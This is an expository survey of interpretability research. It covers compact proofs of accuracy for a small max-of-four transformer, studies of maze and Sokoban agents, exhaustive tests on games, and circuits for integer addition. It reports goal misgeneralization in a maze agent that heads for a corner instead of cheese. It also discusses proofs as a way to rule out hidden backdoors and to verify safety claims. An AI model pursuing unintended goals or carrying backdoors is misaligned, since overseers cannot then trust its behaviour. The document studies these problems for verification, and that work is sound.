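The network is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and without the neurons that follow attention in the modular-addition networks. The four numbers reach the answer through attention, and the last number also has a direct route to it. Three tables of 64 × 64 entries therefore describe nearly everything the network does. For a sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the logit of a possible answer c is

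α₁V(t₁, c) + α₂V(t₂, c) + α₃V(t₃, c) + α₄V(t₄, c) + D(t₄, c).

V is the copying table and D is the table for the direct route. The attention weights α₁ to α₄ add up to 1, and each αᵢ is proportional to e raised to the power A(t₄, tᵢ), where A is the attention table. Two smaller tables adjust for the position of each number, but they hardly matter. When the researchers set the attention adjustment to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

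In all 151 trained networks, the attention score barely depends on the last number and rises by about 1.236 when the number being attended to increases by one. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 (e^1.236) times the weight of the number just below it. Between 20 and 19, the weight splits 77% to 23%, and between 20 and 10, the ratio is over 200,000 to one. In the copying table, the entry that links a number to itself is on average 21.7 higher than the others in its row, while the entries for the direct route are only about 2.5 in size. So the network attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

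This account also suggests that sequences such as one 20 and three 19s are difficult. The 20 gets 53% of the attention and the 19s get 47% between them. With average table entries, copying then puts 20 ahead by only about 1.5, and the direct route could reverse that lead.

Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the domain. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said that running one network on the whole domain takes a minute or a minute and a half. Adding a fifth number to each sequence multiplies the running time by about 128, so running all 151 networks would take two or three weeks instead of a few hours.

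### A program that returns a guarantee

A proof of performance in this work consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. (The argument treats arithmetic as exact, and the researchers left the rounding errors of real computers to later work.) The argument has a fixed length, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

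Researchers use their explanation of the network to decide which calculations the program can skip. The argument has to hold for all weights, so a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If the network works differently from the explanation, the program returns a low number.

Two proofs need no explanation. The empty proof requires no computation and guarantees at least 0%, while brute force returns the exact accuracy. Between them, a program could run half the sequences, count the others as wrong, and guarantee about 50%. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that guarantees more accuracy than this method does with the same amount of computation. The cubic proof described below needs about 2²⁵ operations, against 2⁴⁷ for brute force. By the paper's count, that is enough to run only about four sequences, but the proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

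Gross told Filan that he prefers proof length to tests that measure only faithfulness, because "the whole network" is a perfect explanation of the network under those tests. Another possible explanation, for a perfectly accurate network, is "it computes the maximum", which is short and correct but doesn't explain how the network does it. A short proof rules out both answers because it has to connect the explanation to the weights without repeating the network's whole computation.

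The program must also account for whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, if the explanation treats the direct route as unimportant, Gross and colleagues replace that route's contribution with a worst case, rather than with zero or its average. They call this a "pessimal" ablation. For each wrong answer, the program finds the last number whose direct contribution favours that answer most, and uses that contribution for every sequence. If the right answer still has the highest logit, it has the highest logit for every possible last number. The drawback is that the program may combine several worst cases that never occur together.

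### Why three distinct numbers are enough

The compute needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof reduces every sequence to simpler ones. For example, in the sequence (x, y, m, q), m is the largest number, q is the last, and x and y are different numbers smaller than m. If the network is right on (x, x, m, q) and (y, y, m, q), it is also right on (x, y, m, q). The program therefore only needs to check *pure* sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

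To see why, compare the right answer m with a wrong answer w. Let d be the lead that the direct route gives w over m. This lead depends only on the last number, which stays the same. Since the attention weights add up to 1, we can add d to the contribution of each position. Multiplying by the positive sum that normalises the weights then shows that w beats m exactly when the sum over the four positions of

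e^A(q, tᵢ) × (V(tᵢ, w) − V(tᵢ, m) + d)

is positive. Each term depends only on the number in its own position. If y contributes more than x, replacing x with y can only help w. So if w wins on the mixed sequence, it also wins on at least one of the two pure ones.

As an example using the average figures above, suppose w is m − 1, the direct route favours w by 2, and the last number is small enough to ignore.

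| Number in a position | Attention relative to m | Lead it gives m − 1, plus 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | −19.7 | −19.7 |
| m − 1 | 0.29 | 23.7 | 6.9 |
| m − 2 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.2 |

A sequence with m, m − 1 and m − 2 has a total of −12.6, so the model outputs the right answer. This total lies between those of the pure sequences, which are −5.9 (with m − 1 twice) and −19.3 (with m − 2 twice).

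The proof works because each number keeps the attention weight that the network gives it. A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, so a cruder proof could assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful number. But then the largest of the four numbers would get no attention, and the guarantee would be 0%.

The adjustments for position complicate this because they make a number's contribution depend on where it stands. The program therefore assumes the worst order of the first three numbers and the worst contribution from position, which leaves 178,816 cases, about 1% of the domain. Most of the reduction in operations comes from calculating the tables once and looking up their entries, instead of running the network for each case.

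The program then counts how many sequences the successful cases cover. Suppose the largest number is 30, the last is 20, and two of the other three positions hold numbers below 30. There are 3 × 30² = 2,700 such sequences. If 29 of the 30 smaller numbers pass the check, the program counts 3 × 29² = 2,523 sequences as correct. One failed case removes 177 sequences from the count, although the network may answer most of them correctly. This is partly why the guarantee averages 0.9531 while the true accuracy averages 0.9992.

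The cubic proof uses little of the explanation. Gross told Filan that it needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The program doesn't rely on attention rising with a number's size.

The same method works when there are too many sequences to check one by one. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. For the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes.

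| Length of sequence | Estimated accuracy | Accuracy guaranteed by the cubic proof | Operations for brute force | Operations for the cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ |

The estimates in the second column come from sampling, which estimates average accuracy better than a proof does. For the largest of four numbers, a guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 787,000 sequences that the model might get wrong, compared with about 50,000 after a thousand correct answers on random sequences. But the proof doesn't depend on chance, and it identifies sequences that the model definitely gets right, so nobody could have hidden a backdoor among them. With four numbers, a tester could also run the model on the remaining 787,000 and find its exact accuracy with about a twentieth of the work of brute force.

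### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

A program that runs in less than cubic time can consider only pairs of numbers, of which there are 4,096, rather than every combination of largest number, last number and one other. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 variants of such a proof, which rely more heavily on the explanation.

Attention rises with a number's size, so numbers well below the largest get little of it, and the program can treat them as a group. It chooses a gap, assumes the worst about all numbers at least that far below the largest, and checks whether the model would still give the right answer. If a sequence has a smaller number closer to the largest than that, the program counts the sequence as wrong. With a gap of 6, this applies to about 28% of all sequences.

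The program also finds the worst case for each part of the network separately, so it can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose that when the largest number is high, one part adds 10 to the right answer's lead and another subtracts 10, and that when it is low, both add 0. The two parts always cancel, but their separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so the program would deduct 10 from the lead. The researchers reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for worst cases, which raises the average guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702.

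Other variants avoid calculating the full attention table. The table's largest singular value is about 620 times the next, so two lists of 64 numbers describe the table well. One list applies to the last number and is nearly constant. The other rises with the size of the number receiving attention. The program calculates the pattern these lists describe exactly and bounds the rest. It can treat the direct route similarly.

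The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 (exact) | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
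| Simplified direct route | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Both simplified | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest treatment of attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and the direct route | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers it by another 25 points. The simplified variants don't save any work at this size because they all still calculate the full copying table. They would save work only in larger networks.

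Some variants failed almost completely. When the program simplified the direct route and used only singular values to bound the error, the average guarantee fell to 0.00000338, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. These are probably sequences in which all four numbers are the same, since there are 64 of those and copying is unreliable for about the first seven numbers.

### Measuring how much an explanation covers

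The last column of the table gives each proof's *unexplained dimensionality*, the researchers' measure of understanding. This is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming that the structure used by the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of three tables of 4,096 entries and two of 256, for a total of 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴.

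Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. In support, they note that they couldn't find a way to check the copying table with little computation, which fits with their not knowing how the network copies 64 numbers through a representation with only 32 dimensions. They also learned a little from the proofs that worked. Replacing the direct route with its average over all last numbers hardly changed the guarantee, so that route must depend little on the last number. But they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network.

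Proofs that use more understanding give weaker guarantees overall. The researchers attribute this to compression rather than a flaw in the method, since a shorter description of an imperfectly regular network leaves out more detail. A fairer comparison uses the same proof on different networks. The simplified attention table is more faithful to networks in which the main pattern dominates more strongly. In one group of proofs, this dominance explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee, and a network one standard deviation above average in dominance had a guarantee about 2.6 percentage points higher. For longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, dominance explained 22% to 42% of the variation.

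Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for grading any causal explanation of a network, because the tightness of the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. However, the grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the program, since the averaging trick doubled the guarantee without adding anything to the explanation.

### Small errors with large worst cases

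The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the part of the network that seems to do nothing. The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise. These remainders have little effect on attention, but the program has to prove that without calculating the whole product.

A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so it limits how much a noise matrix can affect the attention scores. The table gives these limits for the noise in one network. The first column of figures shows the largest difference in attention score that the noise could make between two numbers. The second shows the same limit in steps, where one step is the usual difference in score between neighbouring numbers.

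| Method | Largest difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look at every entry | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices and use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use the largest singular value of each of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |

The real noise is too small to change which of two neighbouring numbers gets more attention. But a program that looks at the four matrices separately has to allow for the possibility that a number 6 less than the largest gets just as much attention. The separate limits are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and multiplying them assumes that each matrix stretches exactly the vector that the one before it stretched most. The directions don't actually line up this way, but nobody has found a short argument showing why. A limit of 43 is still usable. A simpler method, which left more structure in the remainder, gave a limit so large that the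 guarantee became trivial.

The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose a step in a network adds up 32 small errors of equal size and random sign. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is typically about √32, or 5.7, times a single error. In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign and the total is 32 times a single error, which is 5.7 times the typical total. After four such steps, the worst case is about 1,000 times the typical one. A guarantee that has to cover the worst case soon becomes vacuous, even if the real errors stay harmless.

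Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that can kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers mostly study the structure that produces a behaviour and spend little time ruling out everything that could disrupt it. Gross told Filan that essentially all the work in these proofs goes into the error terms, which account for those possible disruptions. The methods for handling them carried over unchanged from the largest-of-four task to the later work on S₅ and modular addition.

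Gross and colleagues suggest in their paper replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. This would give up the guarantee, but the estimate might stay useful in networks where the guarantee is vacuous. In the interview, Gross described several ways to keep more of the guarantee. Researchers could train a network further to suppress noise that has no function. They can't remove noise from circuits that do useful work elsewhere, but they might rearrange the network so that its vectors overlap in a systematic way that takes little compute to check. They could also prove what they can about the structured part and check a random sample of the entries in the rest. Gross had not yet worked out how good a bound the sampling would give.

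### Attempts on larger networks

For each of these proofs, researchers had to study one task and write a program for it by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this process for language models. A *crosscoder* is a separate network trained to describe a model's activations at many layers using a single list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The proof uses the crosscoder's description as the explanation and puts an upper bound on how far the real model can depart from it.

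The limit on the error grows from layer to layer. If a layer can enlarge a difference by at most a factor of K, the error after that layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any new error the layer introduces. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 at each layer (figures chosen for illustration), the limits after each of the first four layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0.

Much of the new error comes from neurons that respond to several features at once. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders trained on a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature made up 30% of the total. The researchers then added a penalty for interactions between features, which raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron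 preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovers, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

The resulting bounds are informative within a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. It is also unclear whether the proof would be shorter than brute force, because it has to consider pairs of features. Gross told Filan early in the project that he hadn't yet checked whether this would take less computation than running the model on the data.

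Gross doesn't expect to shorten proofs about today's deployed models, except by merging nearly identical inputs, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. He thinks most explanations more complicated than that would make the bound vacuous. He is more hopeful about high-stakes uses where developers would accept the drawbacks of changing a model to make proofs about it feasible.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies this approach to a model the size of GPT-2. Somani removed one type of operation from the model, replaced the attention heads that a circuit needs with short programs, and used an automated solver to check claims about the result. For the task of recognising which quotation mark opened a passage, the solver verified a circuit with three connections. For the bracket version of the task, the extracted circuit was exact only if it included all 144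 attention heads. The guarantees apply only to the modified model, on a stated set of inputs.

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and make a narrower claim. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism found on one input and certifies that it persists when the numbers inside the network change slightly. The method doesn't cover replacing one word with another, so it can't establish what happens on a different prompt. Its bounds also loosen as the network's dimension grows, with a gap of 30 percentage points in one layer of GPT-2. Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit in a vision model agrees with the full model for every replacement value within a continuous range, which is closer to a worst-case ablation.

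Even if researchers could prove a tight bound on a large model, they would still have to choose what to prove. Filan objected that a guarantee about average performance on training data does little to rule out rare, catastrophic behaviour on future inputs. Gross replied that the proof could cover a much broader set of inputs, such as every sequence up to a certain length, and could use a second model to judge whether each output is dangerous. The second model might be wrong, but Gross hopes that a short enough proof would show people whether outputs pass that model's test because they are safe or only because they look safe.

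## Maze agents tested on every square of a maze

The networks discussed so far process each input separately. Other networks act in steps, and each action affects the next input. The simplest place to study them is a *gridworld*, a board of squares on which a program, the *agent*, moves one square at a time, for example towards a goal. A *state* is a full description of the board at one moment, and the agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state.

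An open 5 × 5 board with an agent and a goal on different squares has 25 × 24 = 600 states, so a computer can check a policy on all of them almost instantly. The board has 40 edges between neighbouring squares, and if each can be a wall or a gap, there are 2⁴⁰ layouts and about 660 trillion states, too many to check that quickly. Even if we allow only layouts with exactly one route between any two squares, 557,568,000 remain.

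An agent with memory has more possible inputs than one without, because its response to a state can also depend on everything that happened before. Ten moves in four directions give up to about a million histories from each starting state, so running such an agent once on each of the 600 states doesn't cover all its inputs.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network without memory that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights, receives the maze as a 64 × 64 image, and chooses between moving in four directions and staying put. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. AI safety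 researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

The mazes have no loops and are up to 25 squares wide. The largest have 337 free squares, so once the walls and the cheese are fixed, only 336 squares are left for the mouse. But there are about 10⁷⁵ ways to lay out the walls, so the researchers could test every square of a maze but only a tiny share of the possible mazes.

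| Measurement | Squares covered in each maze | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of the mouse's preferred moves | every position of the mouse | a selection |
| Redirecting the mouse | every target | 100 |
| Swapping activations, average effect | every position of the mouse | 30 |
| Swapping activations, effect on the likeliest move | one | 200 |
| Removing the influence of the cheese | one | 100 |
| Predicting whether the mouse reaches the cheese | one walk from the start | 5,239 |

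To make the maps, the team put the mouse on each free square in turn, ran the network, and drew an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus the probability of moving down. The maps include squares that the mouse might never reach by itself. They lose some information, since an arrow of length zero can mean that the mouse stays put or that it is equally likely to go left or right.

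A map that covers every square of a maze can still be misread. In a longer forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team explains that they had expected the agent to have two goals, the cheese and the corner, and had dismissed mazes where it went to neither as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake and the agent's goals were richer than those two.

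### Redirecting the mouse to every square

About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 × 16. Each grid, called a *channel*, is a rough map of the maze. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 in which the positive activations moved when they moved the cheese. They then removed the cheese, set a single activation in one of these channels (number 55) to a high value, and checked whether the mouse went to the matching place in the maze. They did this for every free square in 100 mazes.

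The researchers' score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves along the shortest path to the target. For a three-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of making no wrong move is 0.081, and the score is its cube root, 0.43. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average score was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. With a probability of 0.695 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time.

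Trying every target showed that the score fell as targets got farther from the route between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner. The forum post opens with an animation of a successful redirection, which the team admits it picked because it looked good. A reader who saw only that animation would overestimate how well the method controls the mouse. Real cheese also attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

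These results come from 100 mazes. By the 3/n rule, a result that held in all 100 could still fail in up to about 3% of other mazes.

### When an average over every square hides the effect

If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's position, then replacing their activations with those from another maze that has the cheese in the same place should change nothing. The team tested this on every free square of 30 mazes by measuring how much the action probabilities changed.

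| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered for the 11 channels and not for the others, as predicted. But the 0.88% should have been close to zero, and it was higher than either figure for the random channels. The researchers found these results somewhat weak. They suspect they picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general, and they note that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones.

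The second point seems important because the cheese should matter most where the mouse has a real choice, and most squares don't offer one. In a maze with 300 free squares, a swap that completely reversed the mouse's choice at three junctions and did nothing elsewhere would have an average effect of only 1%. The team also looked at *decision squares*, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, swaps from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the likeliest move at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So one well-chosen square per maze was more informative than an average over all squares. The 11% still means that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position.

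### What the agent's goals are

To find out when the mouse goes for the cheese, the researchers sampled 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top-right corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to that square in a straight line.

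The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that cheese attracts the mouse partly by looking close, but the evidence is thin. Leaving that distance out lowers accuracy only to 81.7%, and among 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the effect disappeared in three and reversed in one. The effects of the other two distances had the same direction in all 13.

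The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that its representation of the cheese goal is spread over many channels and can be redirected. A commenter on the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Someone replied with a broad definition of motivation as any part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target moves with the cheese when there is cheese. Under that definition, changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is also changes its motivation.

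The experiments fit the belief reading at least as well. A mouse that always looks for cheese, but is misled about where the cheese is, would go to the same squares as a mouse with a new goal. In another experiment, the team recorded activations with and without cheese in a maze and subtracted the difference from the activations in later runs in that maze. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese, but adding the difference had almost no effect. This makes sense if the difference is a signal that cheese is present, because adding the signal again would change little in a network that already detects the cheese. Redirecting the mouse to more squares wouldn't settle the question, because both readings predict the same heatmap.

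*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later extended the work to mazes with several targets and found no specialised channel for each target. Regions of strong negative activation marked the places of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected things. The team had guessed that the negative values in channel 55 of the original network were mostly irrelevant.

### Sokoban agents, which have memory

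In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Four boxes and a player can be arranged on an open 8 × 8 board in about 38 million ways, few enough for a computer to list. But the most-studied Sokoban agents carry activations over from one move to the next, so their next move depends on those activations as well as the board, and listing every board would not cover every case.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that sometimes walks in a circle, returns to exactly the same board, and then does something else. A table with one action per board couldn't describe this behaviour. The plan they could read from the agent's activations changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent seems to use them as extra time to plan.

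All the main results on these agents come from samples of levels. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 3,000 games to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They then changed the activations to try to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. In the network's last layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. Each test used 200 levels, but these were all eight rotations and reflections of only 25 handmade levels.

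The choice of levels may matter a lot. On hard levels from a standard collection, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe for the agent's own path to try to change its next move. They succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% if any of several alternative moves counted. With their probe for boxes, the rates were 49.3% and 82.5%. The two teams used different networks, interventions and definitions of success, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but success on the handmade levels may not carry over to other levels.

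The teams also disagreed about how the agent plans. Bush and colleagues saw plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and concluded that the agent runs something like a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find where their network might store the value of each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't compare several plans and pick the best.

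In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to that network to examine its weights. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that store planned movements, with separate channels for different directions. Certain weights extend a path by one square, forward from a box or backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. This looks much more like search, and the researchers now think the path activations themselves act as a rough measure of value.

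When the researchers erased the memory of the 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37. They argue that an analysis of weights applies to all inputs, unlike one based on particular examples. That is true of each step, since the network uses the same weights on every square of every level. But whether the steps produce a good plan on a given level depends on everything else in the network, including 21 channels that the researchers couldn't label. They tested this on samples. For example, they measured the effects of changing a channel on 10,000 moves.

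*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) also used a sample, training the probes of Bush and colleagues on 3,000 games played by networks of different depths. The shallower network started with a less complete plan and caught up over the next few moves.

### Small games and complete tests

Few studies run a trained agent on every state to test an explanation of it. Those that come close mostly explain which input features matter and do not examine the network's internals.

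In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Dennis Gross (2026) examined a policy trained to choose treatments in a mathematical model of sepsis. A program built every state the policy can lead to, usually far fewer than the model contains. The analysis found that the policy relied mostly on earlier doses and not on the patient's condition, a weakness that ordinary evaluation had missed. The coverage is complete only if the policy chooses every treatment. If a doctor overrode one dose, the patient could end up in a state the program never built.

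Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, used enumeration to test a faster approximation of their measure of a feature's importance, meant for larger domains. The exact measure requires a calculation for every subset of the features, and each calculation averages over all states. They compared the approximation with exact values in tiny domains, including a 2 × 4 gridworld and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states.

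*STACHE* (2025) explains one decision at a time by finding the connected set of states in which the agent would take the same action. In a small taxi game, this set had only 3 states for a trained agent's decision to pick up a passenger and 125 for a decision to drive south.

*Information Compression and Performance Evaluation of Tic-Tac-Toe's Evaluation Function* (2022) counts 5,478 valid positions in tic-tac-toe, so the game would suit a complete test. *Decision-making and control with diffractive optical networks* (2022) tested a trained network on all possible positions, but only to see whether it played well. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used the game to study the internals of language models, because hypotheses about symmetry or strategy can be defined exactly. But a language model receives the board as text, and the researchers varied the format and replaced X and O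 with random characters, so there are many more inputs than positions.

The most thorough enumeration is in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026). Instead of training the networks, Garrido Merchán had a language model write their weights directly from the rules of each game. The tic-tac-toe network follows a familiar list of priorities, starting with winning if possible, then blocking, then creating two threats at once. A check of all 4,520 unfinished positions found 80 in which the list wasn't enough, and the network stores those as exceptions. A random sample of 100 positions would have missed all 80 about one time in six. In the pencil-and-paper game Dots and Boxes, 556 of 4,095 positions needed exceptions, mainly because completing a box is sometimes a mistake.

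Testing every input can also make a network look better than it is if the test measures the wrong thing. In the chess endgame of king and rook against king, the network chose a legal move in all 175,168 positions, and when it could checkmate in one move, it did so 84.9% of the time. But its move brought checkmate closer in only 7% of positions, and it won 0.57% of 3,000 simulated games against the best defence.

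Full-size Connect Four has around 10¹³ positions, so Garrido Merchán had to sample games, and the sample depended on the opponent. The network won more than 99% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 800 against a program that looked four moves ahead.

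## Integer addition and 2-SAT, finite tasks with too many inputs to run

Adding two five-digit numbers is as exactly defined as tic-tac-toe, but it has ten billion possible inputs. At the speed Gross gave for the largest-of-four networks, running one small network on all of them would take ten hours or more. Ten-digit addition has 10²⁰ inputs and would take about 11 million years. Researchers can shrink the domain, as Somani did by verifying the quotation-mark circuit on only 1,280 inputs. If they want to keep the whole task, they need a substitute for running every input.

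### Carries that run through every column

In 77778 + 22222, the units add to 10, so a 1 carries to the tens. The tens add to 9, and the carried 1 makes 10, so another 1 carries to the hundreds. This continues to the left end, and the answer is 100000. If the first number ended in 7 instead of 8, nothing would carry and the answer would be 99999.

Such long chains are rare. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 45 add up to 10 or more, which starts a carry, and 10 add up to exactly 9, which passes on a carry from the right. The chance that a carry starts in the units and runs through the other four columns is therefore

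0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. A random sample of 10,000 questions contains no such chain about 64% of the time, although the full domain contains 450,000 of them.

Transformers have an extra difficulty because they write the answer from left to right. They have to output the first digit straight after the equals sign, even though that digit may depend on the units.

### A network that looks two columns to the right

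Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the ten billion addition questions. They sorted the questions into three classes: those with no carries, those where a column carries by itself, and those where a carry passes through a column that sums to 9.

They then worked out how the network finds a digit in the middle of the answer. One attention head adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries. Another checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or to exactly 9. A third checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more. Removing the head that adds the digits raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The researchers think the neurons then look up the answer among the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations,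 but they didn't test this step.

If this explanation is right, the network should get 445 + 555 wrong. The correct thousands digit is 1, but the hundreds and the tens both add up to 9, so neither carries by itself. The carry starts in the units, which the network doesn't use for the thousands digit, so it should output 0 there. Quirke and Barez found that the network did well on questions like 45 + 55 but had a high loss on those with longer carry chains, like 445 + 555.

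The explanation also predicts roughly how often the network fails. A chain causes an error if it starts in one of the three rightmost columns and passes through at least two more. The probability that such a chain starts in a given one of these columns is 0.45 × 0.1², or 0.45%. A question can't contain two such chains, so the three probabilities add up to 1.35%. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 12,621 failures per million for a one-layer network, or 1.26%.

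The three classes were too coarse to show the problem. The class that contains the long chains had the lowest final training loss, below 0.001, perhaps because it also contains short chains like 45 + 55. Quirke and Barez caution that these loss figures aren't very informative, because the classes differ so much in frequency. For closer tests, they wrote more than 100 questions by hand and labelled the long chains separately.

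### Three states for each column

Adding a second layer almost eliminated the failures. Quirke and colleagues explain the two-layer networks by giving each column one of three states. A column that adds up to 10 or more definitely carries, one that adds up to 9 might carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less doesn't. A step called *TriAdd* then combines neighbouring columns, changing "might" to "definitely" if a carry arrives from the right. In 77778 + 22222, the units definitely carry, so every other column does too, and the first digit of the answer is 1. In 77777 + 22222, all five columns might carry but none definitely does, so the first digit is 0.

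| Networks trained to add | Failures per million questions |
|---|---|
| Five digits, one layer | 12,621 |
| Five digits, two layers (two networks) | 0 and 0 |
| Six digits, two layers (four networks) | 2, 0, 0 and 0 |
| Ten digits, two layers | 0 |

The training data for these networks included extra long chains. In one-layer networks, adding more of these chains sped up training but didn't lower the loss, so the second layer seems to have been essential.

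Quirke and colleagues call a network *known-good* if they understand its algorithm and circuits, have identified and tested every edge case, and find at most one error in a million questions. They count all seven two-layer networks as known-good, although the one with two errors per million narrowly misses the standard.

The accuracy requirement is more useful for short numbers than for long ones. In a million random five-digit questions, about 45 have a carry that runs through every column, so a network that always failed on these would miss the standard. With ten digits, the chance of a full chain is 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or about 1 in 2.2 billion, so a network could get all 45 billion of these questions wrong and easily meet the standard. Evidence that it gets them right has to come from the edge cases the researchers wrote by hand and from their explanation of the algorithm.

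### When a few questions can stand for a class

Five columns with three states each give 3⁵ = 243 carry patterns. Someone could test one question per pattern instead of ten billion questions, but this would be enough only if the network handles carries the same way for every question with the same pattern. The rules of addition don't guarantee this, even though they make the correct carries depend only on the pattern.

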